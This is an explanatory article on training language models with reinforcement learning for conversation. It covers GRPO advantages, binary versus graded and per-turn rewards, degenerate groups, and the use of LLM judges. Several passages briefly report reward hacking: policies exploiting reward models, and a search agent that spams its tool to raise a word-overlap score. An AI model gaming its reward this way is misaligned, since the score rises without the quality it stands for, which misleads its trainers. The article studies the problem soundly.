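# Graded per-turn rewards for training language models on open-ended conversation

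## How a reward trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, its action receives a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. It has worked best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Graded per-turn rewards are an attempt to extend it to open-ended conversation, where replies are better or worse by degrees and the result depends on several replies in sequence. A graded reward can take many values rather than only two, and a per-turn reward applies to one reply rather than the whole conversation.

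### The terms, on one support conversation

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chat assistant that a parcel never came, although the tracking page shows it as delivered. The assistant asks for the order number, and the customer sends it. The assistant explains that the courier went to the wrong address and offers a refund or a replacement. The customer picks the refund, and the assistant confirms the amount and the date.

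The language model behind the assistant is the policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. It writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on all the text so far. One complete reply is a turn, so this conversation has three. A whole conversation that the policy produces for training is a rollout. A second run from the same opening message would give a different rollout, perhaps one in which the assistant never offers a refund.

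A reward is a numerical score for the model's behaviour. An outcome reward is one score for the whole rollout, given after it ends, such as 1 if the customer got the refund and 0 otherwise. A per-turn reward is a score for one turn. A rater might give the three turns 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, because the opening question was curt, the second turn solved the problem and the third settled the remaining details.

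The return from a given turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation. Here it is 1.7 from the first turn, 1.5 from the second and 0.6 from the third. A trainer can also discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor below 1 for every turn of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the return from the first turn drops to about 1.5. Language-model training mostly doesn't discount. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual set-up as one reward for the entire response and a discount factor of 1. With an outcome reward of 1 and no discounting, the return from every turn is 1.

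A return means little on its own. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.7, which could be good for a hard question or poor for an easy one. The advantage accounts for this by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the return the policy usually gets from that point. If conversations like this one typically collect 1.2 from the second turn onward, a return of 1.5 is an advantage of +0.3.

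### The policy gradient

Training changes the numerical weights inside the model. The policy gradient is the direction of change that raises the expected return fastest, and Lambert writes it as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and J for the expected return. The policy π assigns a probability to the action a at step t, given the state s, which is all the input the policy had at that step. A is the advantage, and E is the average over rollouts produced by the policy. Training computes the change of weights that would make each sampled action more probable, and applies that change in proportion to the advantage. A positive advantage raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

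The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each token contributes its own term to the gradient. The logarithm also corrects for frequency. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, and this division cancels the advantage a common reply would otherwise get from appearing more often in the samples.

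The baseline reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction, as long as it does not depend on the action being evaluated. Without a baseline, rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 would make all three support turns more likely, including the curt opening. That weak reply would become less likely only slowly, over many samples, as better replies gained more probability.

The reward enters the formula as a plain number. It does not need to come from a differentiable equation, so a program, a person or another model can supply it. This makes it possible to try the method on conversation.

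The formula also doesn't define what counts as a step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on working out which actions led to a result, distinguishes two cases. When a model writes a single answer, each token is an action, and the next state is the text with that token added. When it acts over many turns, the natural action is a whole turn, and the next state includes a response that the policy did not write. The standard recipe does not cover the second case, because its prompts come from a fixed dataset and, as Lambert points out, a reply has no influence on the next prompt. In the support conversation, a reply does influence what comes next, since a customer who gets a curt question may answer curtly or leave.

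### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Algorithms differ largely in how they compute the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice in earlier work, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the remaining return at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) removed this network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy and uses their average reward as the baseline.

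1. Sample a group of G rollouts from the same prompt. Shao and colleagues took 64.
2. Score each rollout, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread.
5. Assign the result to every token that the policy wrote in that rollout, and update the weights.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the formula for the advantage of rollout i:

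$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take four attempts at one mathematics problem, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the two wrong ones less likely. (Some software divides by G − 1 when it computes the spread, which gives slightly smaller values. A course from Hugging Face, a company that publishes machine-learning software, lists 0.53 and not 0.50 for a group of eight with four correct.)

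With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The single correct answer now gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so comparing them cancels out the prompt's difficulty, which a separate network would otherwise have to estimate. That estimate is hard to make for long answers. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that a model which revises its own reasoning may later contradict what it wrote first, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward. When they compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to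 GRPO once they had tuned it, so GRPO's advantage was mainly convenience.

Training with the advantage usually includes two safeguards. Clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO, stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved beyond a set ratio of its old value, which limits how far a single batch can move the policy. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to a reference model. Practice has since become less strict. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* leaves the KL penalty off by default and lets users skip the division by the standard deviation, because that division can favour questions of some difficulties over others.

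### Why checkable mathematics came first

In the first GRPO experiments, Shao and colleagues scored answers during training with a reward model, a network trained to predict quality, rather than an exact checker. The reward model's own training labels came from checking answers against a rule. The 7-billion-parameter language model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

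Later that year, in *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a deterministic function that compared the answer with the known one or tested whether the response met a stated constraint. A response that passed received a fixed reward, and one that failed received nothing. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Guo and colleagues then used this method at scale to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer that matched the reference received 1 and any other received 0, with a further reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

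Comparing two short strings suits this training partly because it costs almost nothing, even for the roughly 5.3 million answers scored in the run (10,400 steps of 512 answers each). Paying people to read that many answers would be far too expensive.

Consistent scoring matters because the division in step 4 can magnify small differences between scores. Suppose a judge gives four equally good replies scores of 0.71, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.71, which differ only because of noise. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as if two replies had been right and two wrong. An exact-match checker always gives the same answer the same score, so it never creates such a gap.

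A checker is also hard to fool, because a wrong number earns 0 however confident the prose around it. A reward model only approximates the judgement it stands for, and training pushes the policy toward outputs where the approximation fails. Guo and colleagues did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen the policy exploit them during large-scale training. They also left proofs out of the mathematics data because a proof's correctness is difficult to determine, so the method covered only the mathematics that the checker could grade. Even an exact check can train bad behaviour if it measures something other than the goal. Verma trained a search agent on word overlap with the correct answer, which a program can compute exactly, and the agent ended up spamming its search tool.

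### Three choices that are easy to confuse

In the mathematics recipe, the reward for correctness was binary, covered the whole rollout and came from a program. These three choices are independent. For example, a customer's rating of one to five stars at the end of a chat is a graded outcome reward, and a yes-or-no mark on each reply is a binary per-turn reward.

Whether a reward is binary or graded depends only on how many values it can take, and a program can compute either kind. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines a verifiable reward as a whole number from 0 to K, which is binary when K is 1. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graded reward computed by a program, the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. Guo and colleagues added it to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese, and accepted slightly worse performance to make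 the text readable.

**A reward can cover a whole rollout or a single turn.** When Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO, they also tested a variant similar to per-turn rewards, in which a reward model scored every step of a mathematical solution. They normalised these scores across the group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end, so tokens in different steps could receive different advantages. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this variant beat the version with one score per answer. Unlike a solution, which the policy writes entirely, a conversation also includes a user's turns.

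**A program or a judge.** The reward can come from a program or from a judge, which may be a person, a language model prompted to give a score, or a reward model trained on labels. A judge can return just a yes or no, either once per conversation or once per turn, so "verifiable" does not mean the same thing as "binary".

### What an ordinary conversation offers

The support conversation is closer to mathematics than most conversations are, because it has a success condition, which is whether the refund went through. But a rollout that reaches the refund in three clear turns scores 1, and so does one that takes nine turns and asks for the order number twice. Many conversations have no success condition. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress and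 suggests a single practice run and then rest. Neither reply is incorrect, and there is no reference answer for a program to compare them with.

A single reward for the whole conversation is always possible, but it works poorly for long conversations. GRPO would give the curt opening question the same advantage as the turn that solved the problem. Zhang calls this equal treatment crude but workable for shorter outputs. In an agent's task, which can run for 10 to 100 or more turns, dozens of correct actions can get the same penalty as the one wrong action at turn 3 that came before them.

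Finally, programs can confirm that the shop issued the refund or count the words in a reply, but they cannot directly test whether the explanation was clear or the tone right. When Guo and colleagues moved on from mathematics to general requests such as creative writing, editing and role-play, they had to use reward models, which they had kept out of the reasoning training. They used these models only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

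## What a correct-or-incorrect reward leaves out

GRPO learns by comparing rollouts, and in conversation a binary reward often leaves too little to compare. If every reply in a group gets the same reward, the update has no signal. When four acceptable replies of different quality all get 1, the reward doesn't show which is better, and a single label for a long conversation doesn't show which turn made the difference. More sampling or a different baseline can restore the signal, but neither can rank the acceptable replies or identify the turn that mattered.

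### Lost signal

A degenerate group is one whose rewards are all equal. How often such groups occur depends on the policy's chance of success on the prompt, p, and on the group size, G. If the rollouts are independent, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance of a degenerate group is the sum:

$$D(p, G) = p^G + (1 - p)^G$$

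*AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) applies this formula to a model learning to write kernels, small programs for graphics chips. Early in training, about 6% of its attempts succeed. In a group of eight, the chance that all fail is 0.94⁸, or 0.610, and the chance that all succeed (0.06⁸) is negligible, so about 61% of groups are degenerate and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 25% and groups of four, the two chances are 0.316 and 0.004, so about 32% of groups are degenerate.

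The formula treats success and failure alike. A chat model that gives an acceptable reply 95% of the time would produce a degenerate group of eight 66% of the time, nearly always because all eight replies are acceptable. As Verma points out, the model learns only from prompts on which its attempts receive different rewards, and there are fewer of these as training proceeds. The reward curve then flattens, and a trainer can mistake the lack of signal for a sign that the model has finished learning.

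The actual share of degenerate groups is higher than the formula gives for the average success rate, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the policy succeeds 5% of the time on half its prompts and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average of 25%. With groups of four, the degenerate rates are 81% and 13%, which average 47%, while the formula gives 32% for a success rate of 25%. D is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises more and more steeply towards 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. Because this curve bends upwards, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of D across prompts is at least the value of D at the average success rate.

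*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on Qwen3.5-9B, using school word problems from GSM8K. At the start of training with groups of two, the average success rate was 32.5%, which would make 56% of groups degenerate if it applied to every prompt. In fact 90% were degenerate, because the model never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved 22.5%. In one run with groups of four, 69% of the 800 logged groups were degenerate. About 55% of all groups had only wrong answers and 14.5% had only right ones.

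They then compared the usual group-mean baseline with a fixed advantage, A = 2r − 1, which gives +1 to every correct answer and −1 to every wrong one, regardless of the other answers in the group. After 200 training steps with groups of four, the group-mean version scored 28.4% on the test set, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%, while the fixed advantage scored 73.8%. With groups of eight, the scores were 81.7% and 85.8% respectively. An intermediate formula, which gave each answer in a degenerate group an advantage of only a quarter, scored 45.9% with groups of four.

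The 45-point gap probably overstates the benefit. Those scores come from answers built by always taking the most probable next token. When Nie and colleagues instead sampled answers at random to 200 of the questions, the untrained model already got 81.4% right, and the gap between the two trained versions was only 8 points (85.3% against 93.2%). The large difference between the untrained model's two scores suggests that answer format or length limits, as well as arithmetic, affected the main test. For the groups of eight, they also shortened the answer limit and changed the number of samples per update, so group size was not the only difference. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the fixed advantage did slightly worse than the group mean with groups of eight, at 29.3% against 32.3%. Degenerate groups certainly contribute nothing under a group-mean baseline, but how much this reduces accuracy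 is less certain.

### Repairs for lost signal

A larger group is more likely to contain both correct and incorrect responses. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculated the success rate below which most groups contain only one outcome. It is 15.9% for groups of four, 8.3% for eight, 4.2% for sixteen and 2.1% for thirty-two. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold, so larger groups help little on prompts that the policy almost never solves.

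A model can also fall below the threshold during training. Aphale and Liu trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate example solutions for nearly six passes through the data, then applied GRPO with groups of eight. The model's success rate was 18.7% at the start of GRPO, which implies that 19% of groups were degenerate. By step 200 the success rate had fallen to 2%, which implies that 85% of groups were degenerate, and the model never regained its early performance.

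*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and university partners, uses dynamic sampling, which discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until prompts with both right and wrong answers fill the batch. With several other changes already in place, adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%.

Generating the discarded rollouts still takes computing time. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, show that if a model succeeds with probability p, it needs an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce both a success and a failure. That is 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, about 17 at 6% and 100 at 1%. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to rate image quality, dynamic sampling cut the share of degenerate groups from 15.75% to zero. But it required 1.87 times as many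 rollouts and about 40% more time, and the researchers went back to plain GRPO. The amount of extra computation depends on how the trainer resamples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found that more than 35% of their training questions had no correct rollout. They sampled a few extra attempts at a time for these questions and stopped at the first success. Together with training on fewer rollouts per question, this cut total computation by about 48% with no loss of accuracy.

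Dynamic sampling also changes the balance of the updates. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, on hard prompts, it increases the average penalty for wrong answers more than the average reward for right ones. A right answer to a hard prompt nearly always has wrong answers in its group, so it already had a positive advantage. Many wrong answers were in all-wrong groups with zero advantage, and removing those groups raises the average penalty for the rest. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no lasting benefit from dynamic sampling, since accuracy peaked around step 75 with it and improved further without it. However, the paper's explanation involves removing individual answers, whereas *DAPO* removes whole prompts, so the result may not apply to the original method.

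Changing the baseline requires no extra rollouts. The fixed advantage 2r − 1 is the reward minus a constant baseline of 0.5, then doubled. In an all-wrong group it makes every sampled answer less probable, and the probability this frees must go to other answers, some of them correct. The average effect takes one line to derive. Write q for 1 − p, the chance of a wrong answer. Averaged over wrong answers, the gradient of log π is ∇q/q. An all-wrong group occurs with probability q^G and carries an advantage of −1, so its expected contribution is

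$$-q^G \cdot \frac{\nabla q}{q} = q^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

because ∇q = −∇p. This is a step towards a higher success rate. It works only if the policy has some chance of a correct answer to begin with, and a 2-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues tested did not improve at all from its initial 17.4%.

Xu and Ding instead use a running estimate of the policy's success rate on each prompt as the baseline, so they don't need a group of responses. If the policy has recently solved a prompt 20% of the time, a correct answer gets +0.8 and a wrong one gets −0.2 before rescaling. On five hard mathematics benchmarks, this method beat GRPO by 3.4 points on average.

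The trainer can also change the reward itself. Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 0.4 to a kernel that compiled but failed its tests, which raised the usable share of the training signal from near zero to about 44%. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) tested a similar change on agents that act over many turns. Training with a binary reward lowered the average score from 0.522 to 0.484, while a graded reward raised it to 0.563. A reward with just three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the graded reward's lead over the binary one. Most of the benefit therefore came from some signal in groups where every rollout had failed, and very little from finer distinctions. These agents often failed completely, so the result doesn't show how much finer distinctions would help a chat model whose replies mostly pass.

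### Lost order

Suppose a user asks how to tell a close friend that they will miss her wedding. The policy writes four replies, all polite, relevant and safe. A binary judge accepts all four, while a judge with a graded scale might score them 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Reply | Binary reward | Advantage with group mean | Advantage with 2r − 1 | Graded reward | Advantage with group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
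| Tells the user to be honest | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.3 | −1.34 |
| Offers a general-purpose apology | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Suggests a phone call and some wording for it | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| Does the same and proposes a way to celebrate together later | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.9 | +1.34 |

Updating on the graded reward makes the two thoughtful replies more likely and the two thin ones less likely. The binary reward produces no update when the group mean is subtracted, and with the fixed advantage it reinforces all four replies equally. If every reply the policy could write were acceptable, these equal updates would cancel out on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1, leaving only random drift towards whichever replies were sampled.

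The other repairs also fail because replies to the same prompt share a baseline, so equal rewards give equal advantages. Sampling eight replies might produce one unacceptable reply, which would get an advantage of −2.65, but the seven acceptable ones would all get +0.38. Dynamic sampling would discard the wedding prompt and train on another one. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial zero-reward samples to an all-correct group. One such sample would give all four wedding replies the same advantage, +0.5.

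Comparing groups with each other doesn't distinguish the replies within a group either. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores each prompt by the average reward of its replies and compares that average with those of other prompts in the batch. This gives a degenerate group a non-zero advantage, but every reply in the group gets the same one. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this can give weaker replies too much credit, so they rely on the comparison mainly when the answers in a group agree.

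Ranking answers matters even for tasks with a firm test of correctness. Two of the correct kernels in *AMDKernelVault* ran 2.17 and 9.13 times as fast as the reference code. On correctness alone, both would score 1. Liu and colleagues added a bonus for speed, so the two kernels scored 1.87 and 2.9. Because they capped the bonus, a third kernel that ran 5.18 times as fast as the reference also scored 2.9. Graded scores can tie too, though less often than binary ones.

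A program that compares text with a reference answer can't supply the missing ranking. This comparison works in mathematics because each problem has one answer, and even there the answer needs a standard form. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite the questions so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the answer to the rewritten question was a + b + c. A request for advice can't be rewritten in a similar way. Requiring an exact match with one reference reply would give all four wedding replies a 0, turning a group of good answers into an all-wrong group. Counting shared words gives a graded score, but it measures wording, not quality. "Your refund will arrive on Friday" and "Your refund will not arrive on Friday" share nearly every word but contradict each other, while "Expect the money by the end of the week" means roughly the same as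 the first and shares no words with it.

### Lost location

Suppose an assistant spends eight turns helping a customer change a flight. In the first five, it finds the booking and a suitable new flight. It quotes the wrong fee in the sixth, defends the mistake in the seventh, and corrects it and apologises in the eighth. By then the customer has given up, and the conversation gets a reward of 0. If two of the four conversations in the group succeeded, each of the eight turns gets an advantage of −1, including the five useful ones at the start. Had the customer stayed and changed the flight, three of the four conversations would have succeeded, and all eight turns would have got about +0.58, including the one with the wrong fee.

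These errors average out over enough conversations, because a helpful turn occurs more often in successful conversations than in failed ones, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose a better opening question raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. A binary outcome at these rates has a standard deviation of about 0.5, ten times the difference the trainer needs to detect. Even after about 200 conversations with each opening, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in such a comparison, would be as large as the difference itself. The other seven turns also affect the outcome, and the policy changes while the trainer collects the evidence.

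This failure comes from using one label for the whole conversation, so a star rating at the end has the same problem. For example, when a model questions patients, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), a successful conversation can contain both useful and wasted requests for information. *EIBench* (2026) points out that in emotional support, some turns improve the user's state and others worsen it.

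*TRACE* (2026) describes a run that was going well until one turn made it fail. A web-browsing agent had to compare a workshop's fees in different cities and had already opened a page listing them. At turn 6 it searched that page for the phrase "fees greater than", copied from the question. The search found no match, and the agent concluded that the answer was zero. In all five failed runs that the researchers examined, the agent already had the information it needed when it made a misleading search like this one.

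### When a binary reward is enough

The main argument for a binary reward is that an exact check is hard to game. *DAPO* used one for this reason, as did Han and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues had done the same for DeepSeek-R1. This protection comes from the program that does the checking, so a judge model that answers yes or no can still make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit. Having only two values does help in one way, because extra length or flattery can't raise the reward of a reply that already passes, whereas on a graded scale any feature the judge rewards can keep raising the score.

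Sparse rewards, which arrive only when the agent reaches a goal, have also worked in dialogue. Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, built an environment in which an agent searches for and books restaurants, hotels and trains for a simulated user. The agent earns a reward only when it sends the right request, with the right details, to the search or booking software. Their training method works as follows:

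1. At each turn, the agent writes several alternative replies, and the simulated user answers each one, so the conversation branches.
2. When a branch produces a correct request, the method drops the other branches and continues from that point.
3. At the end, it labels the agent's turns on the successful path as good and the rejected alternatives to them as bad.
4. The model then trains on these labels.

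After training on 926 scenarios, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model made every required request in 59% of test conversations, up from 34%. PPO on the same scenarios, with a reward for each correct request and a small one for correct formatting, reached 45%. Lattimer and colleagues considered per-turn rewards but rejected them because such rewards would have required expensive human labels or a judge model, and because they worried that intermediate rewards could draw the agent away from its final goal.

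The result is strong evidence that nobody has to grade every reply, but weaker evidence for a strictly binary outcome reward, because each correct request earned an equal share of the total. An agent that met three of four goals scored 0.75. The branching also recovered some of the information about which replies affected the outcome. When two replies to the same message led to different results, the method could credit one and penalise the other, although chance in the rest of the conversation could still make those judgements wrong. Branching works only when the trainer can rerun a conversation from the middle, as with a simulated user.

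A binary reward is therefore enough when a program can test the result that matters and one success is about as good as another. The policy also has to succeed on some attempts and fail on others. With groups of eight, most groups contain both successes and failures when the success rate on a prompt is between about 8% and 92%. A binary reward doesn't identify which turns affected the result, but this matters less when conversations are short or take little compute to simulate. A booking agent can meet all these conditions early in training. Once it books correctly almost every time, the remaining differences are in how many questions it asks and how clearly it explains the options, and a binary reward for the booking doesn't measure either.

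## Scoring an open-ended reply on a graded scale

When no program can test how good a reply is, a person or a judge model has to score it. They can rate each reply on a fixed scale, pick the better of two replies so that a reward model can learn scores from the choices, or compare all the replies in a group with each other. GRPO uses only the differences in score between replies to the same prompt, so a scoring method is useful for this training only if it gets those differences right.

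### Ratings, reward models and comparisons

A Likert scale is a short series of ordered levels, usually with a description of each. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) asked judge models to rate replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) against a list of criteria. A trainer can map the five levels onto 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and use the result as a reward. This method is called pointwise scoring because the judge sees one reply at a time.

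A reward model learns from choices instead. Each training example has a prompt x, two replies, and a label for the one that a person preferred. The model gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If people prefer one reply to another 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 1, so either-or choices produce a graded score. A tie can count as half a win for each side, as in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026). Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the choices determine only the differences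 between scores. Such a shift doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean.

The third method needs no separate score. Yu counts each comparison as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and sets a reply's advantage to its average result against the rest of the group. Four replies clearly ranked from best to worst get advantages of +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1. These average zero, so the method needs no baseline. For single-step tasks, Yu proves that the average update raises the policy's chance of beating a reply from its current version.

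### Ties and compressed scores

A scale with many steps may still carry little information. Suppose a judge scores four replies out of 10 and gives each an 8. Every advantage is zero, as it would be if a binary judge had accepted all four. If the last reply gets a 9 instead, the mean is 8.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the advantages are about −0.58 for the first three replies and +1.73 for the last. One correct answer and three wrong ones would give the same advantages, and so would scores of 2, 2, 2 and 10. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a doubtful one-point difference the same weight as an eight-point gap.

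A random extra point falls on good and bad replies equally often, so its effects cancel out over many groups and leave only noise. But if the judge tends to give the point to longer replies, the effects add up and the model learns to write longer replies. A lower bound on the standard deviation limits the damage in both cases, but it can't separate replies that the judge scored the same.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how often scores tie. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four replies to each prompt from Llama models of two sizes. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Its scores tied for 67% of the pairs of replies to the same prompt, compared with 16% for the reference scores that came with the data.

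Judges are often checked by correlating their scores with reference scores across all replies, which can hide this problem. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 on this check, which looks acceptable. But about three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts, because some prompts led to better replies than others. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. When Landesberg used the scores to pick the best of the four replies, the improvement over random choice was 21% of what perfect picks would have achieved. Landesberg tested selection, not training, but GRPO also depends on score differences between replies to the same prompt, so the same weakness should affect it.

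The judge matters as much as the scale. On the same 500 prompts and with the same kind of score, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B achieved 19%.

### Comparing instead of scoring

A judge may give two replies the same score even when it can tell which is better. Landesberg took 7,000 pairs and asked GPT-5 directly which reply was better, allowing it to declare a tie. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9% with direct comparison, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of the pairs, one reply was deliberately unhelpful, which made the overall result look better. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's separate scores had tied although the reference scores favoured one reply. When asked to compare these replies directly, GPT-5 chose one 98% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

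Yu found a similar gap in a task very different from conversation. The judges read 2,046 short descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. They scored each one from 0 to 10, compared them in pairs, and ranked whole groups. Yu checked the results against the game's reward, counting a tie as half right so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy when scoring | When ranking a group | When comparing two | Share of scores that tied |
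|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger model, was slightly better than Flash-Lite at ranking but slightly worse at scoring. It gave nearly half of the descriptions either a 0 or a 9, which lost the distinctions between them. When two attempts were almost equally good, every method was close to guessing. Accuracy was low overall partly because the game's reward withheld the landing bonus if the engines were still firing slightly, a rule that wasn't in the judges' instructions.

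More accurate labels should lead to better training, but the evidence for this is mixed. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and varied only the way the judge's opinions became rewards. The untrained model scored 32.1 on a test of report quality. After one pass through the training data, five pointwise methods averaged 39.0, and comparing every pair in a group of eight reached 46.3. A knockout tournament reached 52.3. It works as follows:

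1. Shuffle the eight reports into four pairs, and have the judge pick a winner from each.
2. Give each winner a point, and pair the winners again until one report remains.
3. Repeat the whole tournament twice with new shuffles.
4. Add up each report's points and rescale the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

By the end of the second pass, the best pointwise method had caught up with full pairwise comparison (50.7 against 50.6), while the best tournament reached 55.1. The same model judged both training and the test, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Running four tournaments per group instead of three lowered the first-pass score by 6 points, so differences of this size could be partly chance.

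Liu and colleagues found that neither pairwise choices nor ratings worked consistently better when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, pairwise choices led to a score of 0.312 and ratings to 0.296. With DeepSeek-V3.1, pairwise choices led to 0.306 and ratings to 0.317. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, pairwise choices led to 0.172, below both the 0.310 from ratings and the untrained model's 0.266.

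A stricter test by Landesberg also favoured scores. GPT-4.1-mini picked the best of four replies by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs. Scoring achieved 26% of the possible improvement and comparison 12%, although comparison used 2.4 times as many tokens. For GPT-5, the figures were 80% and 69%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's 80% is so far from its 21% in the main experiment that the small sample deserves little weight. Still, a trainer can't assume comparison will help, and should first test the judge on replies as similar to each other as those in a training group.

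### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A trainer can also break ties without any comparisons, by using more of the judge's output than the rating it writes. Just before a judge model writes its rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each digit. The expected rating is the average of the possible ratings k, weighted by their probabilities p(k):

$$E = \sum_k k \, p(k)$$

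Suppose the judge writes a 4 for two replies. It gave the first a 90% probability of a 4 and 10% of a 5, and the second a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 5. The expected ratings are 4.1 and 4.4, so the second reply scores higher. Tokens other than ratings also have some probability, so the trainer drops those tokens and rescales the rating probabilities to add up to 1.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested whether such averages agree better with the same judge's direct comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and an ordinary 5-point scale, the scores conflicted with the comparisons in 23.3% of pairs. Averaging over the probabilities on a 100-point scale reduced this to 14.9%. Part of this reduction comes from how they define a conflict. Two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the comparison favours one reply, and averaged scores rarely tie. They also tested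 the two changes separately on four judges. The finer scale reduced conflicts more than averaging did for three of them, and averaging reduced conflicts slightly more for Llama-3.1-70B. Finally, they trained two models on pairs of better and worse replies chosen using the averaged scores. The models' win rates, adjusted for reply length, were 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points higher than when ordinary 5-point scores were used to choose the pairs.

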